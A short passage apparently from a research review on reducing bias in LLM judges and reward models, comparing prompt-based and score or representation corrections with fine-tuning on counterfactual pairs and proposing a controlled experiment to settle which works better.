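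A longer prompt can also harm a weaker judge that handles it badly. Llama 3.3-70B, the weakest of Soumik's judges on LLMBar, lost 13 points there with the combined strategy. DeBERTa's result shows that subtracting a curve or removing a direction adds no knowledge. Fine-tuning on content pairs could teach a judge to notice errors it had missed, which is the best reason to expect it to be worth its higher cost.

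It is unknown whether fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs works better than these corrections, because the main comparisons by Soumik, Huang and colleagues, Fein and colleagues and the CallM researchers don't include the same judge fine-tuned that way. Scores from separate studies can't answer the question, since the judges, cues and tests differ. A direct test could start from one reward model trained on ordinary preferences, then fine-tune one copy and correct the scores or representation of another. Both copies should be given the same tests and the same number of labelled examples, or an advantage for fine-tuning could come from having more data.
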